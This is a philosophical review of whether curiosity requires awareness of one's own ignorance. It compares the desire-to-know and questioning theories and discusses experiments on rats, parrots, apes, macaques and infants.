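Inan places curiosity between awareness of one's ignorance and the desire to know. *Curiosity and Ignorance*, the opening essay of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *Symposium on Themes from Work of Ilhan Inan* (2016), adds that this awareness arouses curiosity only in someone who is interested. Two readers of a headline about the head of UEFA, European football's governing body, may both notice that they don't know who that is, but only the one who cares about the politics of sport becomes curious and reads the article.

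Haziza treats curiosity and the desire to know as the same state, whereas Inan thinks curiosity causes the desire. In *The Philosophy of Curiosity* (2012), Inan had already questioned the definition of curiosity as a desire to know. So someone can accept that curiosity involves awareness of ignorance and still deny that curiosity is a desire.

Being aware of one's ignorance also differs from wanting to know. In Inan's example, Sherlock Holmes has the concept *the murderer of Smith* and is aware that he doesn't know whom it refers to. Inan (2016), in *Afterthoughts on Critiques to The Philosophy of Curiosity*, counts this as metacognition because Holmes is attributing a property to one of his own concepts. Desire does not seem to require such a judgment. A person can want to be healthy without believing that she is ill. *Afterthoughts* reports a similar objection from Williamson, who holds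 that someone unaware that her beliefs might be wrong can still want to know what is in a box. Inan agrees about the box, but says that the requirement to recognise one's fallibility was meant only for curiosity about whether a proposition is true. Haziza's refinement, however, brings awareness of ignorance and the desire to know closer, because it is hard to see how someone could want to pass from ignorance to knowledge without in some way registering that she is ignorant.

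Inan doesn't hold that all curiosity requires awareness of ignorance. His example is a caveman without language who has lost his axe. The caveman can represent the axe and places, so he may be able to form a representation of *the location of the axe*. Being unable to fill in the place might irritate him enough that he starts searching, even if he never reflects on what he does or doesn't know. Inan suggests that some people may prefer to call this "proto-curiosity", and that animals and infants may have it too. In Inan's view, the caveman only wants to find his axe and has no desire for knowledge.

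### A demanding reading and an undemanding one

But finding the axe involves coming to know where it is. Whether the caveman wants to *know* this depends on how much a desire about knowledge requires.

On a demanding reading of the desire-to-know view, a curious creature needs a concept of knowledge. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* interprets the view in nearly this way, as saying that a curious creature has a desire-like attitude containing a symbol that means KNOW or LEARN, though it allows that the symbol could be nonconceptual. Whitcomb considers whether a child could want knowledge under some simpler concept. Aristotle, for example, had no concept of H₂O, but when he was thirsty he wanted H₂O under the concept of water. Whitcomb doubts that this helps, because small children and animals probably don't have even a simple concept of knowledge. Changing the goal from knowledge to true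 belief doesn't help, since they probably have no concept of true belief either.

Haziza requires only that a curious creature reliably detect its lack of knowledge and act to remove it, not that it have the concept of knowledge. Haziza uses this standard to answer the argument from metacognition. Nagel also defends a version of the desire-to-know view on which curious animals need not reflect on their own minds.

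The two readings set these entry conditions for being curious about Q:

- **Demanding:** the creature has a concept of knowledge and wants, for its own sake, to come to know Q, thinking of this as knowing.
- **Undemanding:** the creature reliably detects whether it knows Q. When it does not, it is motivated to act in ways that reliably lead it to know Q, and not purely as a means to something else.

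The final clause of the undemanding condition comes from the refined analysis. It is needed because detecting and acting are enough to make a state about knowledge, but a creature that sought knowledge only to get food would not be curious.

The undemanding condition still excludes a good deal. Suppose a cat sniffs at a closed box, works the lid off, looks in and walks away. It might have been responding to its lack of knowledge about the contents, or just to closed boxes. If the cat left a box alone after watching someone pack it, that would support the first explanation. If it opened every box just as eagerly, including one it had just closed itself, it would give no sign of detecting what it knows.

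### What English usage can settle

Most of Haziza's evidence consists of sentences that sound right or wrong to adult speakers. Those judgments might reflect how people use the sentences in conversation rather than the nature of curiosity. "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know" might sound odd because the first half is often a polite request for an explanation, which the second half takes back. But this can't fully explain the oddness, because it sounds just as strange to say that Ann is curious who came to the party but has no desire to know, even though Ann isn't there to request anything.

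Suppose, then, that "curious" does imply "wants to know". It also seems odd to say that a newborn baby is thirsty but has no desire to drink, yet few people would conclude that the baby has a concept of drinking. When we say that a creature wants something, we don't normally specify how it represents what it wants. The demanding and undemanding readings differ on exactly that point, so Haziza's sentences are equally compatible with both.

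Everyday usage doesn't settle which animals are curious, either. As Haziza points out, people readily say that a cat is curious, but they just as readily say that it wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about its own perception. Anyone who takes the first remark as evidence about the cat's mind has the same reason to accept the second. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* goes further and sets everyday descriptions aside, because its subject is what curiosity is, not how people ordinarily conceive of it.

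But a theory of what curiosity really is still has to be about curiosity, and ordinary usage helps determine which states count. It distinguishes curiosity from wanting to know when the pharmacy closes, and it counts against calling a state curiosity if a meal would satisfy it. A researcher who finds a state that makes rats investigate a maze, and that fades as they learn, can use these distinctions to argue that the state is curiosity. Experiments are needed to determine whether the rats detect their own lack of knowledge or respond only to features of the maze.

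## Can curiosity be a question without any thought about knowledge?

On the questioning view, a rat in an unfamiliar maze keeps exploring because it is in a motivating state directed at a question, such as *what is around here*. Such a state would be more than a response to the walls and smells in front of the rat, but it would not require the rat to have any thoughts about what it knows. Three philosophers developed the view between 2010 and 2018. They agree that the content of curiosity is a question but disagree about what kind of attitude curiosity is and what satisfies it.

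### A desire with a question as its content

Like Whitcomb, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig points out that small children and animals can be curious without the concept of knowledge. He proposes that a curious creature sees its goal as ascertaining whether something is so. But a creature without the concept of knowledge probably lacks the concept of ascertaining too, so the point also counts against Kvanvig's proposal. Whitcomb finds the same problem with justified belief, and infers that a creature can be curious without any concept of whatever satisfies curiosity.

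This conflicts with the combination of two common assumptions: that curiosity is a desire, and that the content of a desire always includes a concept of what would satisfy it, as the content of thirst includes water. Whitcomb keeps the first assumption, because curiosity moves people to act and ends in satisfaction much as thirst does. That means giving up the second and taking the content of curiosity to be just the question. The rat then needs concepts only for what its question is about, such as places and passages, so lacking a concept of knowledge would prevent only curiosity about knowledge itself.

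Whitcomb adds a parallel with speech. People express a belief by asserting its content, and they express curiosity by asking a question, so the content of curiosity should be that question. The parallel is suggestive, but asking a question doesn't always express a state that has the question as its content. A guest who says "Is there any tea?" may be expressing a desire for tea, and the content of that desire is not the question whether there is any.

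### An attitude of its own kind

*Question-Directed Attitudes* (Friedman, 2013) extends the idea to a family of attitudes that includes curiosity, wondering, inquiry, investigation and suspension of judgment. English uses different grammar for these attitudes than for belief. Alice can wonder whether the bus is running on time, but she can't wonder *that* it is running on time. "Know" and "remember", by contrast, go with both "whether" and "that".

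Friedman does not think grammar settles whether the content of curiosity is a question. "Alice has beliefs about who robbed the bank" also mentions a question, yet the content of each of her beliefs is a proposition. Being curious who robbed the bank might likewise consist of attitudes to propositions that are somehow related to the question. Friedman therefore argues by elimination, trying to show that each plausible alternative fails.

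The contents of curiosity are also logically related to one another. In Friedman's example, Bill is curious whether Alice ate the last slice of pizza, and Carl is curious who ate it. Learning that John ate it would satisfy them both, but learning that Alice did not would satisfy only Bill. Treating the contents as questions explains this well, because a complete answer to Carl's question also answers Bill's. But the desire-to-know view can give the same explanation, since it also includes the question in the content. The example shows that questions belong in the content of curiosity, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge does too.

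Unlike Whitcomb, Friedman denies that curiosity is a desire. This avoids Haziza's objection to Whitcomb that people can desire tea, or the answer to a question, but it makes little sense to desire a question. If curiosity is a separate attitude, it need not follow the rules for desires. However, Friedman's account conflicts with a widely held view in the philosophy of mind that the content of every attitude is a proposition.

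Carruthers's *Basic Questions* (2018) brings the questioning view into psychology. As Carruthers and Williams summarise it, curiosity is an emotion-like motivating state whose content is a question. Interest, which holds a creature's attention on events in plain view, is a closely related state. So is the motivation behind a practical search, which has no name in English.

| | Whitcomb | Friedman | Carruthers in 2018 |
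|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of attitude | A desire | A separate attitude, related to wondering and suspending judgment | A separate emotion-like attitude, related to interest |
| Content | A question | A question | A question |
| What satisfies it | Knowledge of the answer, and nothing else | Coming to know the answer, or something similar | Learning the answer or otherwise coming to believe one |

The last row matters when a creature gets the answer wrong. Suppose the rat glances down a passage and wrongly takes it for a dead end. For Whitcomb, its curiosity only seems satisfied. On Carruthers's wording, any belief that answers the question satisfies it. Nagel objects that a state with this aim would make animals decisive without necessarily making them right, and notes that Carruthers's later writing sometimes names knowledge instead. She also mentions a possible defence, that natural selection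 has already made looking and sniffing generally lead to accurate judgments. The dispute is about what satisfies curiosity, and all three philosophers keep both knowledge and belief out of curiosity's content.

They also differ in how broadly they use the word "curiosity". Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, applies it to whatever state a person is in when a question arises for her, even if she needs the answer only for some task. Someone who has to find out whether the pharmacy is open is therefore curious in Friedman's sense, but not on Haziza's analysis. Carruthers doesn't count the practical case as curiosity, but he gives it the same kind of content as curiosity. Whether to call the pharmacy customer curious is thus largely a choice of words, but the claim that her state has a question as its content is substantive.

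### The argument from metacognition

All three philosophers appeal to curious creatures that cannot think about knowledge. Haziza calls this the argument from metacognition and regards it as the main support for the questioning view. It can be set out as follows:

1. If curiosity is a desire to know, then every curious creature can represent its own knowledge or lack of it.
2. Human infants and many other animals are curious.
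3. Some of these infants and animals cannot represent their own knowledge or lack of it.
4. Therefore, curiosity is not a desire to know.

Premise 1 assumes that a desire to know is partly about one's own knowing. For premise 2, Carruthers describes, in a passage that Haziza quotes, an animal that approaches something unusual, sniffs it and walks around it to see the other side. The behaviour has no obvious further benefit, and in a human we would call it curiosity. For premise 3, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* notes that researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such.

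That disagreement shows only that premise 3 might be true of monkeys. Premise 3 is more secure for bees, but premise 2 is harder to defend for them. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* concedes that no known data show that the mechanisms behind insect exploration are at all like those in mammals. To be convincing, the argument needs one kind of creature that is clearly curious and clearly unable to represent its own knowledge.

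Someone who holds the desire-to-know view could also deny that rats are curious. If curiosity requires representing knowledge, and rats can't do that, then some other state makes them explore. This position is consistent, but it gives two different explanations for behaviour that looks much the same in rats and people.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Haziza rejects the argument without denying that animals are curious. One of the two replies challenges the support for premise 2. A person who sniffed at a strange object and walked around it would seem curious, but would also seem to want to know what it was. If similar behaviour in an animal is a reason to call it curious, it is equally a reason to say that the animal wants to know what the object is.

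Defenders of the questioning view may answer that wanting to know takes more sophisticated concepts than an animal has. Haziza replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that an animal can be curious without those concepts. If curiosity is a desire to know, it needs the same concepts, and an animal that lacks them is not curious.

But researchers can support premise 2 without that assumption by looking for a motivation that makes animals seek information with no further benefit in view and that weakens as they learn. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* takes this approach when it appeals to findings that, in primates, the brain mechanisms that make new information rewarding also process other rewards. Such findings identify a motivation by its causes and effects and leave its content open. Whether the animal can represent its own knowledge is a separate question. If nothing else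 in its behavior suggests that it can, there is some reason to prefer an account of its curiosity that doesn't involve thought about knowledge.

This answers the charge of begging the question, but it makes the argument less conclusive. The evidence might show that rats and people share a motivation without showing that its content is the same in both. Perhaps people represent themselves gaining knowledge, and rats have a simpler version of the state. The argument then depends on preferring a single account of curiosity that covers both.

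### Does detecting ignorance already amount to enough?

The other reply sets an undemanding standard for wanting to know. Haziza quotes Carruthers as accepting that curious animals can "monitor their own states of knowledge". A curious cat investigates when it lacks some piece of knowledge and stops once it has it, so it must somehow be able to tell those two states apart. By Haziza's standard, this is enough for the cat to want to know.

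Which premise this challenges depends on what "represent" means. If detecting one's ignorance counts as representing it, premise 3 is false, because every curious animal detects its ignorance. If representing one's ignorance requires a concept of knowledge, premise 3 may well be true, but Haziza would then reject premise 1, since an animal could want to know something without having that concept. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "represent".

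A questioning theorist could deny that the cat detects its ignorance at all. Carruthers and Williams describe a hungry bird that searches its memory for the place where it stored some food. If it remembers, it goes there. If nothing comes to mind, this failure prompts the question *where food is*, and the bird begins to forage. The bird behaves differently depending on whether it has the memory, but Carruthers and Williams hold that this is just what it is to have or lack a memory. On this answer, nothing in the bird needs to detect that the memory is missing. (Carruthers later added an internal signal of ignorance to the account, which makes this answer harder to give.)

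Another option is to accept that curious animals detect their ignorance but reject Haziza's standard for what they can desire. A hungry animal's body detects a shortage of nutrients and keeps the animal eating until the shortage is gone, yet the animal need not represent nutrition as its goal. Haziza could reply that the standard applies only to what the agent detects, and in hunger only the body detects the shortage. But then the cat itself, not just some process in its brain, would have to detect its ignorance, and the cat's behavior around a strange object doesn't show which of them does.

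The argument from metacognition therefore works against the demanding reading of the desire-to-know view but is much weaker against the undemanding one.

### How the attitude works

If the content of curiosity says nothing about knowledge, something else must explain why curiosity tends to produce it. Carruthers's explanation is that the attitude has the right causes and effects. Carruthers and Williams illustrate them with a monkey that knows there is food in one of two hiding places but not which. The case is a practical search, but they give curiosity the same structure:

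- **Trigger:** the monkey needs the location of the food to get what it wants, and fails to find it in memory. With curiosity, the trigger can be a failure to recognise something.
- **Content:** the monkey enters a state directed at the question *where the food is*, or perhaps *whether the food is in A or in B*.
- **Effects:** the state directly prompts actions that evolution or learning has made effective, such as going closer and looking. It can also lead to planning, just as a frightened animal may consider several ways of avoiding a threat instead of simply running.
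- **End:** the state normally stays active until the monkey acquires a belief that answers the question, such as *the food is in B*, or until a different motivation takes over.

No step requires the monkey to think about its own knowledge. The search ends when the monkey forms a belief about where the food is, because that belief answers the question. The monkey does not also need to believe that it now knows.

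The account still requires a curious creature to have some concepts. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* lists WHAT, WHERE, WHEN and WHO, in capitals to show that they are elements of thought and not English words. The creature also needs concepts for the topic of its question. A pigeon that is curious about when food will arrive, for example, needs the concept FOOD. Carruthers sets a low standard for having a concept. As Nagel reports, Carruthers thinks a creature that wants food must be able to identify some kinds of food, and he credits bees with concepts such as HOME.

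WHERE and WHEN are harder to account for than HOME. Insects can represent particular directions and lengths of time, but *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that the general ideas *where* and *when* require much more. A bee flying home may represent the hive as lying in a certain direction. To be curious where the hive is, a lost bee must represent it as being somewhere without specifying the place. Nagel suggests that the bee's WHERE concept could be the spatial structure of its mental map. The places on the map would then be the possible answers, and the bee would need no separate symbol for places in general. It would still need some way to treat those places as alternative locations for the hive.

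Carruthers also has an explanation for why people nearly always describe curiosity in terms of knowledge. According to Carruthers and Williams, children start with a small stock of concepts for thinking about minds, probably including WANT, THINK, SEE, HEAR and TELL. CURIOSITY is not among them, so people must build it from the others, perhaps as WANT TO THINK. This could explain some of Haziza's evidence from English. "I'm curious who won, but I have no desire to know" would sound contradictory because of how people construct their concept of curiosity, whatever curiosity itself is like. The explanation is speculative, though, and would be more persuasive with evidence that children build the concept this way.

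### Children's first questions

In *Questions in Development* (2020), Carruthers argues that infants have questioning attitudes before they can speak, and that children's first questions express those attitudes and are not evidence of early metacognition. He rejects the natural interpretation of a toddler's "Where ball?", that she knows she doesn't know where the ball is and wants somebody to tell her.

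A toddler who says "Ball gone" expresses a belief about the ball, and few people would conclude that she is thinking about her beliefs. Carruthers treats the question "Where ball?" the same way. In his view, she is already in a state with the content *where the ball is*, and she has to learn how to put it into words. She must also learn that speaking to people is a good way to get an answer, but she could learn this from the results without thinking about what her parents know.

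*Children's Questions* counts against the alternative explanation that toddlers ask questions just to get attention. It analysed every question that four children asked in recorded sessions, at ages from one year and two months to just over five years. The children asked many questions that sought information, and they usually got informative answers. When they didn't, they kept asking, even if the adult had paid attention to them.

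Carruthers's account predicts this persistence, since a questioning attitude should stay active until the child has an answer. But a desire to know would last just as long, so the recordings fit both views. A child who says "I don't know" is harder for Carruthers to explain, because she appears to be describing her own knowledge. He could reply that "I don't know" begins as a way of declining to answer and only later becomes a report about her mind. To test this, researchers would need evidence that a child understands her own ignorance, other than the questions she asks and the phrases she has picked up.

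### Can a question be gradually answered?

Young rats in a new maze run through the corridors and sniff in the corners, and their interest fades as they become familiar with the place. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that this is hard to explain on the questioning view, because a simple question seems to be either answered or not. If a visitor asks "What is near here?" and someone mentions a church a block away, the visitor has an answer. By the same standard, sniffing the first corner should completely answer the rat's question, yet the rat keeps exploring.

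The paper considers a reply based on what speakers mean. If the visitor and a friend have just agreed to go for lunch, a café counts as an answer but the church doesn't. Someone thinking of buying a house nearby might want to hear about both, and about the bus stops. Answers to what a speaker means can therefore be more or less complete. But for this to apply to rats, they would need to have a more elaborate question, something like *what the main landmarks are around here, more or less sufficient for navigating*. The paper finds it unlikely that rats, let alone bees, have such a complicated thought.

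Friedman's account of answers suggests a simpler reply. "Alice came" is only a partial answer to *who came to the party*, and the rat's question may also have partial answers. Suppose a maze has three side passages, each open or blocked. The question *which passages are open* has eight possible complete answers. Looking into one passage leaves four, a second leaves two, and the third leaves one. If the strength of the rat's curiosity depends on how many possibilities remain, it will fade gradually while the question stays the same.

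This works only if the rat is asking for all the open passages. If any one would do, the rat should stop at the first it finds. The questioning view needs an account of how a rat could represent the more demanding question without an elaborate thought. Perhaps the rat's mental map has gaps and the rat is motivated to fill them all, but it is unclear whether a map with gaps counts as a question.

A series of smaller questions might also look like gradually fading curiosity. An infant with a new toy could first be curious what it is, then what happens when she shakes it, and then whether it makes the same noise again. *Children's Questions* found that children's spoken questions shifted in a similar way as they learned during an exchange. This explanation fits a toy that keeps producing surprises better than a maze that only becomes more familiar.

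### Can a question be worth something?

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* also objects that the questioning view makes curiosity unlike every other emotion or desire. Recognising a cake as delicious makes the cake seem good, and recognising a bear as dangerous makes its approach seem bad. This positive or negative value, which psychologists call valence, normally attaches to the thing the creature has just judged. On the questioning view, ignorance of what the bear will do produces the question *what the bear will do*, and it is hard to see how this question could itself seem good or bad.

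Animals have to weigh curiosity against other motivations. A hiker may be curious what a bear will do and also afraid of it. Many researchers think that animals make such choices by comparing the valence of their options, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its likelihood. On this view, if staying to watch the bear has no value for the hiker, the hiker has nothing to weigh against the danger.

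The questioning theorist can assign value to the state of curiosity instead of the question, because frustrated curiosity is unpleasant and getting an answer is rewarding. The paper accepts this but doubts that it helps the hiker, who has to decide before she gets an answer. She could estimate how rewarding the answer would be, but that appears to involve thinking about her own future learning, which the questioning view was meant to avoid. Judging the question by how much insight an answer would bring has the same problem.

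A better reply is that value attaches to the actions that curiosity prompts. If watching animals has been rewarding before, staying to watch this one can seem attractive, and the hiker can weigh that attraction against her fear without representing the reward as coming from learning. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* later says that the questioning account can and should accept that creatures evaluate investigative actions in this way. Once this is granted, the objection no longer shows that curiosity whose content is a question could not compete with fear.

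However, this reply leaves the question explaining less of the hiker's behavior. If the attraction of watching keeps her there, a critic may ask why she needs a question as well, and the motoric theory starts from this objection. Questioning theorists can reply that the question helps explain planning. A hiker who is curious what the bear is eating might move upwind, borrow binoculars or come back tomorrow to look for berries. The question connects these actions, because any of them could provide the answer. But if she chooses among them by comparing how likely each is to give her the answer, she seems to be thinking about her own future knowledge after all. The questioning view is most plausible where a creature relies on actions that usually bring answers, without predicting what it will learn.

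### The entry condition

On the questioning view, a creature is curious about a question Q when it meets these conditions:

- It represents the possible answers to Q as open alternatives, using whatever concepts Q requires.
- This state itself motivates the creature to act in ways that tend to settle which answer is true.
- The motivation normally lasts until the creature acquires an answer or something else takes priority.

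For curiosity in the narrow sense, the motivation must also not be merely a means to some other goal, such as food.

An animal could approach unfamiliar things without representing any alternatives, so approaching them is not enough to meet these conditions. Remembering two places where food has been and visiting each in turn is not enough either. The monkey with the two hiding places would provide better evidence if it looked into A, found it empty and then reached into B without looking. This would suggest that it had treated A and B as rival answers to a single question, so that ruling out A left B as the answer.

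## What do experiments show about curiosity and awareness of ignorance in animals and infants?

Experimenters have mostly studied curiosity and awareness of ignorance separately. To test animals and infants for curiosity, they offer information that brings no reward. To test for awareness of ignorance, they set a problem, vary whether the subject knows enough to solve it, and observe what the subject does when it doesn't.

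### Information that brings no reward

A rat that has just been down one arm of a T-shaped maze usually takes the other arm next, even when there is no food in either. Psychologists call this spontaneous alternation. The choice-bonus agent behaved the same way with nothing but two visit counts, and a rat could in principle do it just by avoiding the turn it made last. An experiment by William Dember in 1956 makes that explanation unlikely. Dember let rats look through glass at one black arm and one white arm without entering either. He then made both arms the same colour and took the glass away, and the rats tended to enter the arm that had changed. They had no earlier turn to avoid, and the two arms now looked alike, so they must have been comparing what they saw with what they remembered. (The agent could do this too, but only if it kept a separate count for each combination of arm and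 colour.)

Animals also give up food or drink for information they cannot use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two options that both lead, after a delay of perhaps ten seconds, to food or nothing. One option immediately signals which it will be. The signal doesn't let the animal change the outcome, yet monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer that option. Pigeons and starlings do so even when it yields five times less food. Wang and Hayden (2019) found that monkeys would give up juice to see what they would have won from a gamble they had turned down. According to *Counterfactual curiosity*, a review of such research, children of four and five playing a card game preferred looking at cards they could have picked to looking at decoys that had never been available. The review also notes that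 other animals are thought to be incapable of mature reasoning about what might have been, so the monkeys may have wanted to see the other prize without thinking about a different choice.

The main alternative to curiosity is that an animal might choose the informative option because it likes the signal that comes before food. A signal that reliably precedes food becomes attractive in its own right, while a signal that precedes nothing has only a weak effect. Pigeons fit this explanation fairly well, since they do not seem to want signals that predict only bad outcomes. Rats fit it less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal comes before the food. The case for curiosity is stronger in monkeys than in pigeons, because monkeys' preference for information grows with the uncertainty of the outcome, and the dopamine neurons that respond to food and water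 also respond to information. Ajuwon and colleagues think the same animal may have both motives.

Experiments with infants usually measure looking. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found that babies of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. They kept watching moderately predictable events, which is roughly where there is most to learn. Poli, Serino and colleagues, in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, compared infants with a computer model that learned as well as the evidence allowed. How long the infants watched a sequence depended on how surprising each event was, how predictable the sequence was overall, and how much progress a learner could make with it.

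Such looking may need only a simple mechanism. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes a simulated infant that shifted from preferring familiar sights to preferring new ones without any added drive for novelty. Its network of excitatory and inhibitory connections was enough to distinguish known from unknown and direct its looking. Infants' handling of objects is harder to explain this way. Carruthers and Williams describe experiments in which babies saw a toy appear to pass through a wall or float in the air. Given the toy afterwards, babies who had seen it pass through the wall banged it on a surface, and those who had seen it float dropped it repeatedly. A general preference for surprising objects would not explain why each group's actions were relevant to the particular surprise it had seen.

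In a much larger study, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, Poli and colleagues (2026) tested 275 infants between eight and fifteen months old, then built the mechanisms of the infants' exploration into recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. The networks chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise, under physical constraints like those on a brain. They came to resemble the human brain in its synaptic development and adult architecture, and they could recombine what they had learned to handle new tasks. The researchers conclude that curiosity helps to produce complex brains as well as resulting from them. If so, curiosity must start before the abilities it helps to build, which would count against the view that it requires a mature concept of knowledge. But a network can come to resemble a brain without developing as a brain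 does, so the simulation supports the conclusion only indirectly.

### Parrots, children and a broken box

Animals might explore just because they like it. To find out whether they also look for explanations, Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, tested 17 kea, New Zealand parrots that play with and manipulate almost anything. The birds learned to push a stick into a clear box, which slid a wooden arm out from under a tray and dropped a piece of peanut. On some later trials the experimenter secretly disconnected the arm, so pushing the stick did nothing, and then put the peanut on the ground by hand. The bird got the same food either way. It then had thirty seconds with the box, where a cardboard screen hid the mechanism from the front but not the side.

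Giving the reward on every trial corrects a weakness in an earlier study by Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii. They trained chimpanzees and five-year-olds to stand a block upright for a reward, then secretly gave them blocks that would not stand. When the two kinds of block looked identical, the children inspected the trick block more than the ordinary one, but the chimpanzees did not. Because failing with the block also meant losing the reward, it is hard to tell what motivated either group.

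Fifteen of the 17 kea peeked into the box at least once, and they did so about equally often whether it had worked or failed. Of 31 three-year-olds who got stickers from a similar box, only 15 peeked. The children were more likely to peek after a failure, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main planned test (p = 0.084). It was significant in two exploratory analyses, one of the number of peeks (p = 0.036) and one of peeking while the experimenter was out of the room (p = 0.035). This is fairly weak evidence that the children wanted to know why the box had failed, and weaker evidence of a difference between the species. The children had received spoken instructions about the box and the birds had not, and the experimenter stayed with the birds throughout.

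The kea may not have noticed that anything was wrong, or they may have enjoyed peeking regardless of what there was to see. An experiment by Schloegl and colleagues, described by Smith and colleagues, gives some support to the second possibility. Kea watched an experimenter put food in one of two tubes, and still peeked into both ends of both tubes. They explored a great deal but gave no sign of recognizing that they already knew where the food was.

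### Looking into tubes

In *Do Apes and Children Know What They Have Seen?*, Call and Carpenter (2001) gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children a choice of two or three tubes, one of which held a reward (food for the apes, a sticker for the children). On some trials the subjects watched the experimenter fill the tube, and on others they could not see which tube she used. They could bend down and look into the tubes before choosing. Most of the apes and children looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went.

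It is natural to conclude that they looked because they knew that they did not know. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, set out three simpler explanations:

- **A learned cue.** Experimenters often use a screen to hide the filling of the tube. An ape could learn that looking pays off after a screen has appeared.
- **General search.** An animal with no idea where food is may just search until it comes across some.
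- **Competing urges.** Seeing food go into a tube creates a strong urge to reach for that tube. Without it, a weaker urge to search takes over.

The cue explanation requires time for the animal to learn, but Rosati and Santos tested each of their free-ranging rhesus monkeys only once. The monkeys still tended to look when they didn't know where the food was. Subias and colleagues used no screen. Their experimenter put a finger into only one of four tubes on some trials, and into all four on others while secretly leaving the food in one.

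Beran, Smith and Perdue (2013) hid food from chimpanzees that had learned to name foods with symbols. The chimpanzees had to name the food to get it. They named it directly if they had seen what it was, and otherwise went to look first. General search does not explain this, because the chimpanzees already knew where the food was and only needed to find out what it was.

When Call and others varied the reward, apes looked more for better food and less when looking took more effort. If competing urges explained this looking, the apes should have looked less for better food, because the urge to grab it would be stronger. They occasionally looked even when they had watched the food being hidden. Call compares this to a traveller who checks repeatedly for her passport, because checking is much less trouble than arriving at the airport without it. Effort and stakes also influenced how the wild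 macaques tested by Subias and colleagues sought information.

Carruthers and Williams have a first-order explanation that is consistent with all this evidence. On their view, the ape looks because it is in a state directed at the question *where the food is*, as was the monkey with the two hiding places. The chimpanzees with the symbols would have a different question, *what is in there*, and neither question is about the animal's own knowledge.

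The passport effect may seem to require more, since a traveller who checks again appears to be doubting her memory. But a simple calculation produces the same pattern. Let V be the value of the food, p the chance that it is in the tube the ape would otherwise choose, and c the cost of bending down. Looking first raises the chance of success from p to certainty, so it is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × V > c

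Suppose the effort of bending down to look offsets 1 unit of food value. An ape that did not see which of two tubes was filled has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so for food worth 10, the gain from looking is 5 and the ape should look. If it did see the filling, its chance might be 95%. The gain from looking is then only 0.5 for food worth 10, which does not justify the effort, but 1.5 for food worth 30, which does. Every quantity in this calculation concerns the food, the tube or the effort, so the ape needs to estimate how likely a tube is to hold the food, but not how likely its memory is to be right.

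Call argues that when apes adjust their looking to effort, stakes and information together, their behavior has the complexity, flexibility and control of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams agree that the looking is flexible but deny that flexibility is enough for metacognition, because a process can control looking without being about the animal's own mind. On this point they disagree more about what counts as metacognition than about what apes can do.

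The tube experiments also bear on whether animals represent a set of open alternatives, which the questioning view requires of a curious creature. Apes chose the correct tube after looking only into an empty one on 17 to 34% of trials, depending on the species. With two tubes, an ape could do this just by avoiding the one it had seen was empty. Marsh and MacDonald used three cups, and two of their three orangutans cut down on unnecessary looking when they could infer where the reward was. This is closer to ruling out answers to a single question, but three orangutans are a very small sample.

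Capuchin monkeys have given contradictory results in these tests, and pigeons failed to look for a stimulus they needed in order to choose correctly. Carruthers and Williams suggest that this may reflect a difference in style, since capuchins try everything quickly while macaques are more cautious, and they note that pigeons do give something up for advance information in other experiments. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes the questioning account hard to test with such animals, because it lets success support the account without letting failure count against it.

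### Toddlers who ask for help

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after three to twelve seconds the infant pointed to the box she wanted. On some trials the infant could not see where the toy went. Half the infants had learned that they could get help by turning to a parent, and the other half had to decide alone.

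Infants asked for help more as the task got harder. After long delays, infants who could ask for help made about as many correct choices as those who could not, but far fewer wrong ones. If they had asked at random, they would have lost correct choices too. For example, an infant who would get six of ten trials right on her own, but asked for help on three at random, would lose on average 1.8 correct choices and 1.2 wrong ones. The real infants asked mainly when they would otherwise have been wrong. The delay alone cannot have prompted them to ask, because these trials all had long delays and the infants still asked selectively.

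Something in the infants must therefore have differed between trials on which they remembered the toy's location and trials on which they had forgotten it. Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants monitor their own uncertainty and communicate it to others. Carruthers's account of the toddler who says "Where ball?" suggests another interpretation. An infant who has forgotten the location may be in a state directed at the question *where the toy is*, and may turn to her mother because doing so has answered such questions before. She would not need to think about her own memory. Infants may also look at their parents whenever they hesitate, with no question involved.

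Hesitation is less likely to explain what younger infants did in *I don’t know but I know who to ask*. Twelve-month-olds faced two adults, one a better source of information. They turned to the better source, and only when they needed information. If they had just wanted reassurance, it should not have mattered which adult was informative. Even so, an infant would not have to think about what an adult knows, or about her own ignorance, to learn that one adult tends to produce answers.

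These experiments complicate the argument from metacognition, which often relies on infants as creatures that are curious but cannot represent their own ignorance. Carruthers and Williams write that no one has suggested that babies in the early looking experiments are capable of metacognition. But Goupil and colleagues have suggested that 20-month-olds are, so a defender of the argument must explain their result in first-order terms rather than assume the infants lack metacognition.

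### Declining hard trials

In the standard test of whether macaques know when they are unsure, a monkey judges which of two lines is longer, or whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one brings a short time-out. The monkey can also decline to answer by touching a third symbol, which moves it straight to the next trial. Most macaques touch this symbol more often as the judgment gets harder, and many researchers have concluded that they are aware of their uncertainty.

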